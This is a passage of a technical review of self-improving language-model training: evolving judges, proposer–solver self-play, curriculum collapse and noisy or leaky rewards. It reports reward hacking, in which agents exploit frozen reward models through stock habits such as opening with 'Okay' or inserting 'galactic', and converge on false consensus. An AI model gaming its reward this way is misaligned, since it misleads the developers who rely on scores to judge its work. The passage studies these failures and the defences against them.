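The first bracket compares new answers with old ones under the old judge. The second compares the new judge with the old one on the same new answers. If the average grade rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and the old judge would have given the new answers 3.8 on average, the change in the answers accounts for 0.3 of the rise and the change in the judge for 0.7.

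Lag inflates the first bracket, and excessive leniency inflates the second. But a large value in either one doesn't prove that something is wrong, because the answers may really be better or the old judge may have been too harsh. Finding out requires information from outside the loop, and the designs below differ mainly in where they get it.

### Rule-checked answers

A program that marks mathematics can teach a judge as well as an agent. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, trained a judge with 1.5 billion parameters that receives the question, the correct answer and the agent's solution. One update cycle runs as follows:

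1. The agent writes 16 solutions to a problem.
2. The judge scores each one between 0 and 1, and GRPO updates the agent.
3. A rule-based checker picks out a correct solution.
4. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that it no longer passes.
5. The judge trains on the pair, using the standard reward-model loss.

The checker doesn't supply the reward itself because it rejects many correct solutions with unusual formatting. In a test by Hong and colleagues, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions. They use it to find good examples, where it is reliable, and leave the scoring to the judge. The check in step 4 is weaker than the one in step 3, since 28% of the solutions the checker rejected in the same test were correct. If the rewriting changed only the format,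 a correct solution could be labelled wrong in the judge's training data.

The table compares this method with a frozen copy of the judge and with the checker alone. The figures are averages over five sets of math problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

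(The paper prints an average of 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen judge, but its five scores average 29.2%.)

Here, when a frozen judge lagged behind the agent, the reward jumped to nearly 1 at around step 120, just as accuracy on one of the test sets began to collapse. Updating the judge prevented this, and the reward stayed near 0.5. The frozen judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* stayed accurate, but that run ended after 100 steps.

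However, the updated judge beat the checker by only half a point. The method needs a checker to select correct solutions in step 3, so only developers who already have one can use it, and they gain little from it.

Hong and colleagues also tracked the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of marked solutions. It stayed at about 89.7% throughout, which they take as a sign of stability. But the judge scored 89.4% before any updates, so the frozen copy also scored 89.4% throughout its collapse, and a fixed test set would not have detected the problem.

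*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) uses the checker's verdicts to train a single model as both agent and judge. The model learns to solve problems, judge whether a solution is correct, choose the better of two solutions and repair wrong ones. The agent's reward comes from the checker throughout training, so the learned judge cannot improve that reward, although the paper describes a virtuous circle in which a better judge gives the agent better rewards. Learning to judge can help the agent only through the shared weights, or if the judge is used after training.

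Some skill seems to carry over between solving problems and judging answers. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only to solve problems raised its average score as a judge from 42.0% to 50.0%, and training it only to judge raised its mathematics score from 49.1% to 53.7%. In a text-only model, though, either kind of training alone slightly lowered the judging score.

The full method scored 58.8% in mathematics, compared with 55.2% for training on solutions alone. The 58.8% appears to include a step in which the model checks and revises its answers. With that step, the solutions-only model scored 56.6%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about 2 points. The same step lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1% to 39.9% because that model misjudged its own answers so often.

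At least one large laboratory has released a model trained with a judge that was itself updated during training. The technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a critic updated on current rollouts. DeepSeek-V4 goes further by using the same model as both agent and judge. These reports are good evidence that the approach is workable at scale, but only a comparison with a frozen critic could show whether updating the critic improved the model.

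### Penalties written during training

No checker can mark a counselling session or a short story. For tasks like these, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep a frozen reward model and subtract penalties from its score:

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ_j h_j(x, y)

Here h_j is 1 if the answer shows bad habit j and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. The list of penalized habits changes during training. Every five steps, a large language model receives 32 recent rollouts with their scores and looks for suspicious patterns among the answers that training is about to reinforce. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if the pattern appears in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole list. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled rollouts trigger it.

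This is an input loop because the agent's habits determine the list and no judge's weights change. The method's developers tested it, under the name Dynalize, on a 35-billion-parameter model over 200 training steps. MindEval scores counselling conversations and EQ-Bench scores fiction.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward-model score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
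| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, the agent with the higher reward had the lower benchmark score. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The penalties delayed and reduced the decline, but the final scores were still below the best ones.

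A penalty removes the incentive for a habit only if λ is greater than the extra score the reward model gives for it. If opening with "Okay" is worth 0.7 points, a penalty of 0.5 still leaves the agent 0.2 better off. This may be why some of the most common habits never disappeared. The method also can't penalize a habit until it has spread far enough to appear in the sample.

Baldo and colleagues also tried the more obvious remedy, retraining the reward model. To its original 30,000 training pairs they added about 15,000 in which the preferred answer lacks the bad habits that the penalties had uncovered. A new agent then exploited the retrained model, mostly in different ways. The researchers conclude that correcting particular biases isn't enough, because the agent will find others.

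That is probably right, but the experiment put retraining at a slight disadvantage. The winning answers in the new pairs also had to be in the top quarter according to the *old* reward model, so the pairs passed on any of its biases that nobody had yet noticed. The judge was also retrained only once and then frozen again, whereas in *Cooper* the judge received new pairs at every step.

### When the proposer, solver and judge all change

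*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) updates three models in turn. The proposer and solver start from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the judge is an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The proposer trains first, for five steps. Its reward for a well-formed task is

max(0, 1 − average judge score of the solver's answers − repetition penalty)

so it learns to write varied tasks that the solver handles badly. It then writes a large batch, and the system keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most. The solver trains on these for 15 steps, with the judge's score as its reward. Finally, the judge trains for eight steps on two kinds of pairs, in equal numbers:

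- The solver's answer beats the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from the solver's solutions to three to five smaller subtasks beats the answer that the solver gives in one go.

The judge's own scores aren't used to make these labels, so training on them doesn't simply reinforce its existing judgments. The labels do depend on an assumption about which method gives the better answer. Mutual-Taught relies on a similar assumption when it corrects the judge with the policy's own improved outputs. R2M instead gives the judge the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activity as it generates text.

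Chu and colleagues tested their assumption by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. In the first round, Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the assembled answer. The two kinds of label were equally common, so by this measure only 54.5% of the judge's training labels were right, barely above chance. As the solver improved, the match rate for labels favouring the assembled answer rose, passing 50% in round four and later reaching 70% to 80%, while the rate for labels favouring the solver fell to about 66%.

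Pairs that always favour the solver could teach the judge to reward anything typical of the solver's writing, including its bad habits, and so make the judge easier to satisfy. The assembled answers counteract this because the solver's usual answer loses in those pairs. The results below fit this account, since dropping the assembled answers did more damage than dropping the other pairs.

| Version | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks | Overall |
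|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 27.25 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 | 34.54 |
| Judge trained without assembled answers | 53.20 | 18.71 | 35.95 |
| Judge trained without proposer's answers | 53.68 | 19.55 | 36.62 |
| Full method | 54.38 | 20.81 | 37.59 |

Chu and colleagues call the updated judge the key to sustained improvement, and it did matter in the later rounds. The version with the frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method was still improving after ten. But the version with the frozen judge still gained 7.3 points, about 70% of the full method's 10.3. We would also expect the two versions to be level early on if the first rounds of labels taught the judge very little.

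The judge didn't seem to become easier to fool. On RM-Bench, a separate test for reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The largest gain, from 85.1% to 89.9%, was on pairs where the worse answer has the more polished style.

The benefit varied considerably with the models used. With a smaller judge, updating added 1.7 points overall instead of 3.1. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct served as the proposer and solver, the whole method added only 1.1 points to the untrained model's score. The title's "zero data" also needs some qualification, because although the proposer and solver use no outside tasks, the judge is an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on preference data.

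### Who judged the gains?

Language models supplied most of the scores for open-ended work in these studies. Both 2024 papers used GPT-4 as the evaluator, and MindEval and EQ-Bench also rely on language models. For J-Zero, Qwen3.6-27B, a relative of the model being trained, judged all or part of two of the three open-ended benchmarks, and Gemma judged the rest.

A general preference for Qwen's style can't explain why the updated judge did better than the frozen one, because both versions trained the same Qwen model. But an agent that learns to score well with one language model may pick up habits that raise its scores with others, as in Zhou's experiment, where judges from other families also accepted more wrong answers after training. A higher score from a second language model therefore doesn't establish that people would prefer the new answers, or that the answers are more accurate.

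Tests with answer keys avoid most of this difficulty. Updating the judge raised J-Zero's score by 1.7 points on those tests, compared with 4.4 points on the open-ended tasks. J-Zero's absolute scores are probably slightly inflated as well, because the researchers used the benchmark results to decide when to stop training. They did the same for the rival methods, so the comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute scores.

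In a human evaluation by Yuan, Pang and colleagues, three annotators compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the later models by growing margins, in line with GPT-4. However, the annotators were the paper's own authors, and M₃'s answers were more than twice as long as M₁'s, so they may have shared the judge's bias towards longer answers.

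## Why do self-written curricula narrow?

A proposer trained on reward tends to cover fewer topics as training goes on, and the solver can learn only from the tasks it receives. J-Zero therefore reduces the proposer's reward when it repeats itself.

### Tasks at the edge of the solver's ability

A difficulty-targeting reward pays the proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one to train a single model in both roles on small programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then receives two of the three parts and has to supply the third, and Python checks its answer. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

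1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer's prompt includes some of its earlier puzzles and asks for a different one, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the new puzzle is different. Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 10.9 points, although none of the puzzles came from people.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, apply the idea to mathematics problems, which a program can't mark without an answer key. The proposer and solver start as copies of one base model and take turns training. The solver answers each new problem ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is

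1 − 2|p − ½|

| Share of attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (R-Zero) | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A target of one half makes sense under GRPO, where a model learns nothing from a set of answers that all earn the same reward. The variance of the rewards, p(1 − p), is largest at one half. Absolute Zero can give its highest rewards to puzzles that the solver rarely gets right, because running the code in Python has confirmed that a right answer exists. In R-Zero, ten answers that nearly all differ may only mean that the question makes no sense.

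After its turn in training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains with the majority answer as the label. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of these labels, measured against a strong model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third as the problems became harder.

The solver's gains don't last either. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6% to 48.1% on a set of mathematics tests in the first round, reached 49.1% by the third and fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round.

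### How one template takes over

A reward that depends only on p can't distinguish between a hundred different questions and a hundred versions of the same one. Let q_a and q_b be the shares of the proposer's questions that follow templates a and b, and let r_a and r_b be their average rewards. Under the simple policy gradient used earlier for self-consistency rewards,

d/dt ln(q_a / q_b) = r_a − r_b

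If the two templates start out equally common and receive rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, then after 30 units of training the first is 20 times as common as the second. The second template becomes rarer only because its reward is slightly lower.

The loop should in principle correct this narrowing, but the correction always comes late because the solver is frozen during the proposer's turn. Once the solver has practised a template, its answers agree more often, so the reward for that template falls and another becomes more rewarding. Even then, the proposer can often restore the difficulty with a small change. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) gives examples from an R-Zero run. Question after question asks for the smallest n that makes a certain polynomial divisible by a second polynomial, and usually only the second polynomial changes.

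Huang and colleagues foresaw this problem and subtracted a repetition penalty from each question's reward. They compared the questions in a batch using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, and grouped those that overlapped heavily. A question's penalty is the size of its group divided by the size of the batch. Removing the penalty lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1% to 45.8%, so it helps, but it has three weaknesses.

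The penalty for repetition is fairly weak. Suppose that 20 questions in a batch of 100 follow one template and hit the 50% target. Each scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. An unrelated question on which 30% of the answers agree scores 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, so the repeated questions still score higher.

It also covers only the current batch, so the proposer can write the same questions in the next one at no extra cost.

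Finally, BLEU compares wording, so it can miss problems that repeat the same mathematics in different words. Li, He and colleagues (2026) note in *R-Diverse* that puzzles about chickens and rabbits reappear as puzzles about cars and wheels. If a farmyard of chickens and rabbits has 35 heads and 94 legs, how many rabbits are there? If a car park has 35 cars and motorcycles with 94 wheels in total, how many cars are there? The two questions share few words, but their equations are identical and both answers are 12. A solver that has learned to do one gains almost nothing from the other.

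Penalties of this kind are still in use. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's version, and *Skill Self-Play* (2026) groups tasks by the share of words they have in common.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds and asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, while R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. Over the same run, the 4-billion-parameter solver's mathematics average fell from a peak of 49.1% to 42.9%, almost exactly where it had started. The 8-billion-parameter solver's average fell much less, from 54.7% to 53.1%.

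Some of the rise in duplicates comes from the store of earlier questions growing every round, just as a growing archive lowers novelty scores. But the duplicate rate under Li and colleagues' own method fell from 59% to 53% even though its store also grew, so growth alone can't account for R-Zero's figures.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, looked at when the narrowing happens. They ran a variant of R-Zero for five rounds and tracked several measures:

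- Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between questions.
- The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct types of question a set contains.
- The novelty rate, or the share of questions that are some distance from everything in earlier rounds.
- Epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure the questions contain.

The Vendi score and epiplexity settled by the second round. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so a developer who watched only those two would have seen no change.

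The questions also became too easy. Between the first and second rounds, the solver's average rate of agreement rose from 50% to 86% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 71% to 92% for the larger one. The proposer was now missing the target that its reward was supposed to set. By the end, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions, about 500 out of 8,000, fell in the range the system accepts for training.

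Mishra measured topic coverage by sorting the roughly 12,500 human-written problems in the MATH training set into 128 clusters by meaning, then assigning each generated question to the nearest cluster. The untrained model's questions fell in 89 of the clusters. After R-Zero training, they fell in 65, and more than a third of them were in the cluster containing the polynomial problems.

### Paying for neglected topics

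Mishra's remedy, called Prism, uses the same 128 clusters in the proposer's reward. The first part of the reward sets the difficulty:

g(p) = 1 − |p − 0.75| / 0.4 if p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise

It is 1 when 75% of the solver's answers agree, 0.375 at 50% and 0.625 at 90%. The second part multiplies this by a bonus for rarely visited clusters:

r = g(p) · (1 + 5 · e^(−n_c / n̄))

Here n_c is the running count of questions in the cluster, and n̄ is the average count across all clusters. At the ideal difficulty, a question in an unvisited cluster earns 6, one in an average cluster earns 2.8, and one in a cluster with five times the average count earns 1.03. The two parts are multiplied, so an impossible question on a rare topic earns nothing. The counts carry over from round to round, so starting a new batch doesn't restore the reward for topics the proposer has already overused.

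Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver instead of from the previous proposer, to discard the habits the old proposer picked up.

With Prism, the questions covered 107 clusters. This is a weak test of variety because Prism rewarded questions for spreading across these same clusters, as judged by the same embedding model. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking with independent measures. The fall from 89 to 65 clusters under R-Zero doesn't have this problem, since R-Zero never used the clusters.

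On Qwen3-4B-Base, Prism scored 61.25% on AMC, a set of school competition problems, and 56.62% on Minerva Math, which is at undergraduate level. These scores are 3.98 and 3.68 points higher than R-Zero's. I would give this comparison limited weight on its own.

Mishra describes the R-Zero baseline as a re-implementation under identical conditions, but its scores match those Huang and colleagues published on all seven tests, to two decimal places. Results for R-Zero also vary a good deal between laboratories. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero on the same base model, and it scored 48.2% on AMC instead of 57.27%. That difference is more than twice Prism's gain.

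Mishra's own breakdown, on the MATH-500 test, suggests a smaller effect. The cluster bonus alone raised the score from 79.60% to 80.46%, and adding the new starting point raised it to 81.02%. Prism scored below R-Zero when the bonus had a weight of 1 or 8 instead of 5.

Prism also uses human data, because people wrote the problems that define the clusters. The clusters never change, so the bonus can't detect a type of problem that the MATH set lacks.

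### Other ways to keep tasks apart

Li and colleagues compare methods of solution instead of topics. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program, with generic variables in place of the chickens and cars, and a second model measures how similar the programs are. The proposer pays a penalty for resembling anything in a permanent store of past questions:

penalty = ½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

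The first term discourages copies of a particular question, and the second discourages crowding into a familiar area.

With this method, the 4-billion-parameter solver reached 52.6% after five rounds and was still improving. It reached 49.6% without the store and 50.5% without the comparison of programs. The questions also became harder, as shown by the untrained model solving 47.5% of those from the first round and 39.0% of those from the fifth. The approach suits mathematics, but it is hard to see what program would represent the content of a request for advice.

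Dineen and colleagues restrict the proposer's vocabulary without changing the reward. For each batch, they block a random 15% or 25% of tokens, except those needed for formatting. If "divisible" is blocked, the proposer has to phrase the polynomial question differently or generate another. It can't rely on one substitute because the next batch blocks different words. Blocking 25% raised the Vendi score by about 15 question types and roughly halved Self-BLEU.

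Keeping tasks varied is easier when they are more structured. *Agent0* and *Tool-R0* (2026) extend the loop to agents that use software tools. *Tool-R0* removes near-duplicates using a signature built from the question, the tool and the correct call to it, then balances the remaining tasks across subjects and levels of difficulty. This guarantees the solver some variety even if the proposer's range of tasks has narrowed.

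In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model on planning problems such as factory scheduling. They reward the proposer for a problem's mathematical structure, including how many constraints matter and how closely they connect, so changing the story from a factory to a hospital adds nothing. They report that this reward works better than one based on the solver's success rate.

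### Bringing in outside material

A proposer that is given only its own output is unlikely to produce anything new. Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, adds between zero and five human-written examples to the proposer's prompt, drawn at random from a small pool. The prompts with no examples allow for questions unlike any in the pool. The solver also trains on the human examples that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

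SPICE, which Yu and colleagues use as a comparison, gives the proposer a document from a large collection. The proposer writes a question whose answer is in the document, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. The proposer earns the most reward when the variance of the solver's results is 0.25, which for right-or-wrong answers again means a success rate of one half. SPICE therefore has the same difficulty target as R-Zero but bases its questions and answers on documents.

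The table gives averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | Outside material | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Retrieved documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

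Both kinds of material helped. On the larger model, R-Few slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which trained on the full set of human examples. Yu and colleagues took the SPICE scores from its developers' report, so small differences between SPICE and R-Few mean little.

These results don't show that variety was responsible, because R-Few and SPICE improve the labels as well as the range of questions. R-Few gives the solver human-written problems with human answers, and SPICE takes its answers from documents.

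Progress also does not always require outside material. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains a vision-language model without any existing images. A proposer describes a scene and asks a question about it, a second role writes code that draws the scene, and a solver answers the question from the picture. The paper reports gains across a wide range of visual reasoning tests.

### Does narrowing cause the plateau?

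In R-Zero, label accuracy falls along with variety and scores, and wrong labels alone could stall the solver. In Dineen and colleagues' runs, 56% to 81% of the proposer's answers were correct in the first round and 32% to 39% in the last, with or without vocabulary dropout.

The clearest case of harmful narrowing comes from *CS224R Final Report*, a small Stanford student project on number puzzles. With a weak bonus for variety, the proposer concentrated on a single hard difficulty level, and the solver's accuracy declined steadily to 40.5%, compared with 59.0% for an ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline. A bonus 10 to 30 times stronger raised accuracy to about 51%. Puzzles generated uniformly at random did just as well, so the trained proposer gave no advantage even when its puzzles were more varied.

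The evidence is more mixed for language models that write mathematics problems. The table shows the average scores that Dineen and colleagues report on six tests after five rounds. KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are existing methods that slow the proposer's loss of randomness during training.

| Proposer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training of either model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
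| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of tokens blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |

Blocking 25% of tokens increased the variety of the questions by about the same amount for both models, but the larger solver improved by 4.4 points while the smaller one got 1.8 points worse. More variety was therefore not enough to improve a solver. It apparently wasn't necessary either, since KL-Cov and Clip-Cov improved the larger solver by about two points but barely changed the length and make-up of the questions.

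Repetition can even help. In Li and colleagues' method, 30% of the solver's training questions are repeats from earlier rounds, and removing them lowered the final score by 1.4 points. They attribute the benefit to less forgetting. If the early labels were more accurate than the later ones, as in R-Zero, that may have contributed too.

J-Zero's early plateau with a frozen judge points to another cause. When Chu and colleagues updated the judge but kept the same kind of proposer and the same repetition penalty, the system kept improving. The quality of the reward evidently limited progress before any shortage of new tasks did, although a better judge may also have led to better tasks.

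Dineen and colleagues come closest to separating variety from label accuracy. They took the final questions from their 8-billion-parameter runs, both with vocabulary dropout and with the ordinary loop. GPT-5-mini solved the questions independently, and they kept only those where its answer matched the proposer's. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. It scored 41.3% with the vocabulary dropout questions and 38.2% with the ordinary ones, so vocabulary dropout still had a 3.1-point advantage after the filter removed most wrong labels.

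Most of that advantage came from two of the seven tests, AMC and Minerva Math, and the dropout questions were also longer and contained more numbers, so variety may not explain all of it. The untrained model scored 30.1%, so even the narrow curriculum, once its answers had been checked, raised the score by 8.1 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the varied one.

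## What happens when self-written tasks are ambiguous or wrong?

Some questions have no definite answer, such as "A bag holds 12 marbles, some red and some blue. How many are red?" A solver that has to give a number might guess 6 in half of its attempts and various other numbers in the rest. R-Zero's reward peaks when half of the answers agree, so this question earns the proposer the full 1.0, the same as a sound problem at the edge of the solver's ability that it gets right half the time. The question also passes R-Zero's filter, and the solver then trains on it with "6" as the correct answer.

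Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, measured how often self-written questions are flawed. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to check 200 questions from each round of an R-Zero run for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguous definitions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the filter, only 27.6% were valid. By these figures, the filter was about 1.7 times as likely to keep an invalid question as a valid one. One likely reason is that the solver's answers to the valid questions matched one another too often, which put those questions outside the range the filter accepts.

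The invalid questions also seem to have held the solver back. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and trained a second copy on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol repaired those 507. The first copy averaged 46.5% on seven mathematics tests, barely above the untrained model's 46.2%, and the second averaged 49.9%. Part of the second copy's gain may come from having a stronger model write 40% of the questions.

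### Seven runs with and without a gate

A data gate is a filter that controls which self-written tasks enter training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the gate matters more than the reward. They used one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The gate runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in the right format enters training.

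The solver's reward was either grounded or based on self-agreement. A grounded reward is 1 for matching the program's real output and 0 otherwise. The self-agreement reward is the frequency reward from earlier (an answer's share of its group), with 16 answers in each group. The proposer earns

1 − the solver's pass rate over eight attempts

Attempts at a grounded proposer's tasks are checked against the real output when calculating the pass rate, while attempts at an ungrounded proposer's tasks are checked against the output the proposer claimed. Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward when every attempt fails. The reward here doesn't drop to zero in that case, so an impossible task earns the maximum.

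The researchers repeated the runs in a small language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression in it evaluates to exactly one integer, so its output can't be ambiguous. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Proposer | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
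| Grounded | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Ungrounded | Self-agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

The Python results are clear. With the gate, even a solver that never learned the real answers came close to one that did. The results in the small language are less clear. Each score comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the 58% without a gate is statistically indistinguishable from the 60% to 63% with one.

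### Two routes to collapse

When the solver's reward was self-agreement, its answers converged on a false consensus, as in Shafayat and colleagues' runs. Pu and colleagues track the gap between the self-agreement reward and real accuracy. In Python without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the answers nearly always agreed and were almost never right. A grounded proposer can't easily correct this, because if every attempt at every task fails, all tasks earn the proposer the same reward, and it can't learn from that reward which tasks to propose.

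Runs with a grounded solver failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or side effects. For example, Python can print the same set of words in a different order each time it runs. A solver that understands the program perfectly may still predict the wrong order, so the reward no longer indicates whether its reasoning was sound. This can't happen in the small language, where runs with a grounded solver stayed near the baseline even without a gate.

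This second explanation seems incomplete. An uninformative reward should leave accuracy roughly where it started, but accuracy in Python fell from 14% to below 1%, so something must have taught the model to answer badly. Training the proposer might have caused this, since the two roles share weights, but the researchers didn't test separate models for the two roles.

### Did a grounded proposer speed up the collapse?

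Two Python runs used a self-agreement reward and no gate, and the one with the grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the proposer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs when it has access to real outputs. The solver's answers to these programs converge easily, and it is rewarded for agreement whether or not the answers are correct.

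The evidence for the paradox is weak. Elsewhere the paper argues that agreement is easiest on *ambiguous* tasks, which fits poorly with this explanation. In the small language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 38% and the run with the ungrounded one at 18%, so grounding may have helped there. Each comparison rests on a single pair of runs. The Python results do show that grounding the proposer's reward in the truth isn't enough to protect a solver whose own reward isn't grounded in it.

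### What a small leak does

The researchers tested how strict the gate has to be by letting it admit each failed program with probability ε. Both roles were ungrounded in these runs. At ε = 5%, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while validation accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Between ε = 20% and ε = 40%, validation accuracy on output prediction fell from 65.1% to 0.4%.

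A developer who watched only the broader validation score, which averaged in other kinds of task, would have missed the collapse. At a 40% leak, that score was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

The leak rate isn't the share of bad tasks in training. If v is the share of proposals that are valid, then

share of admitted tasks that are bad = (1 − v)ε / (v + (1 − v)ε)

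| Valid proposals | 5% leak | 20% leak | 40% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

A leak that is harmless at first can therefore become serious if the proposer starts writing more invalid programs.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a run with a strict gate throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, where the same leak from the first step lowered accuracy by less than a point. A late leak could be more harmful, but the difference could also be ordinary variation between runs. The paper reports no repeat runs, and the only random seed it lists controls which failed programs leak through. The collapse from 67% to below 1% is probably too large to be chance, but the exact thresholds could easily differ in a repeat run.

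### Noisy rewards on fixed tasks

Agents that train on a fixed list of tasks seem to tolerate a good deal of error in their rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a judge that accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. The difference between them is Youden's index:

J = t − f

Let w be the probability that the agent gives a wrong answer. In their simplest model of GRPO,

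dw/dt = −η · (J / d) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and d is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller J only makes this slower. If J is negative, they take over. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and training against it takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect judge. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

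The model assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, so it doesn't cover the earlier case of a judge with persistent blind spots.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 programming problems and, with probability p, reversed every test result for a group of answers. This shrinks the average advantage to 1 − 2p of its correct value, or 60% at p = 20%. Scores stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result up to p = 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at p = 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss there could be larger than 1 point.

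These errors were also random each time a problem came up, so the agent had no consistent mistake to learn. When language models judged the code instead, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines test suites with naturally occurring errors that let some faulty programs pass. Training didn't amplify these errors in any of three model families. But in one run whose overall accuracy looked fine, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

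Pu and colleagues argue that self-play tolerates much less noise than Rad and colleagues' threshold of J = 0 suggests. They calculate J for their gate as 1 − ε, where ε is the leak rate, so J was still 0.6 at the 40% leak where accuracy collapsed. They attribute the difference to feedback, in which bad tasks change the proposer and lead to more bad tasks.

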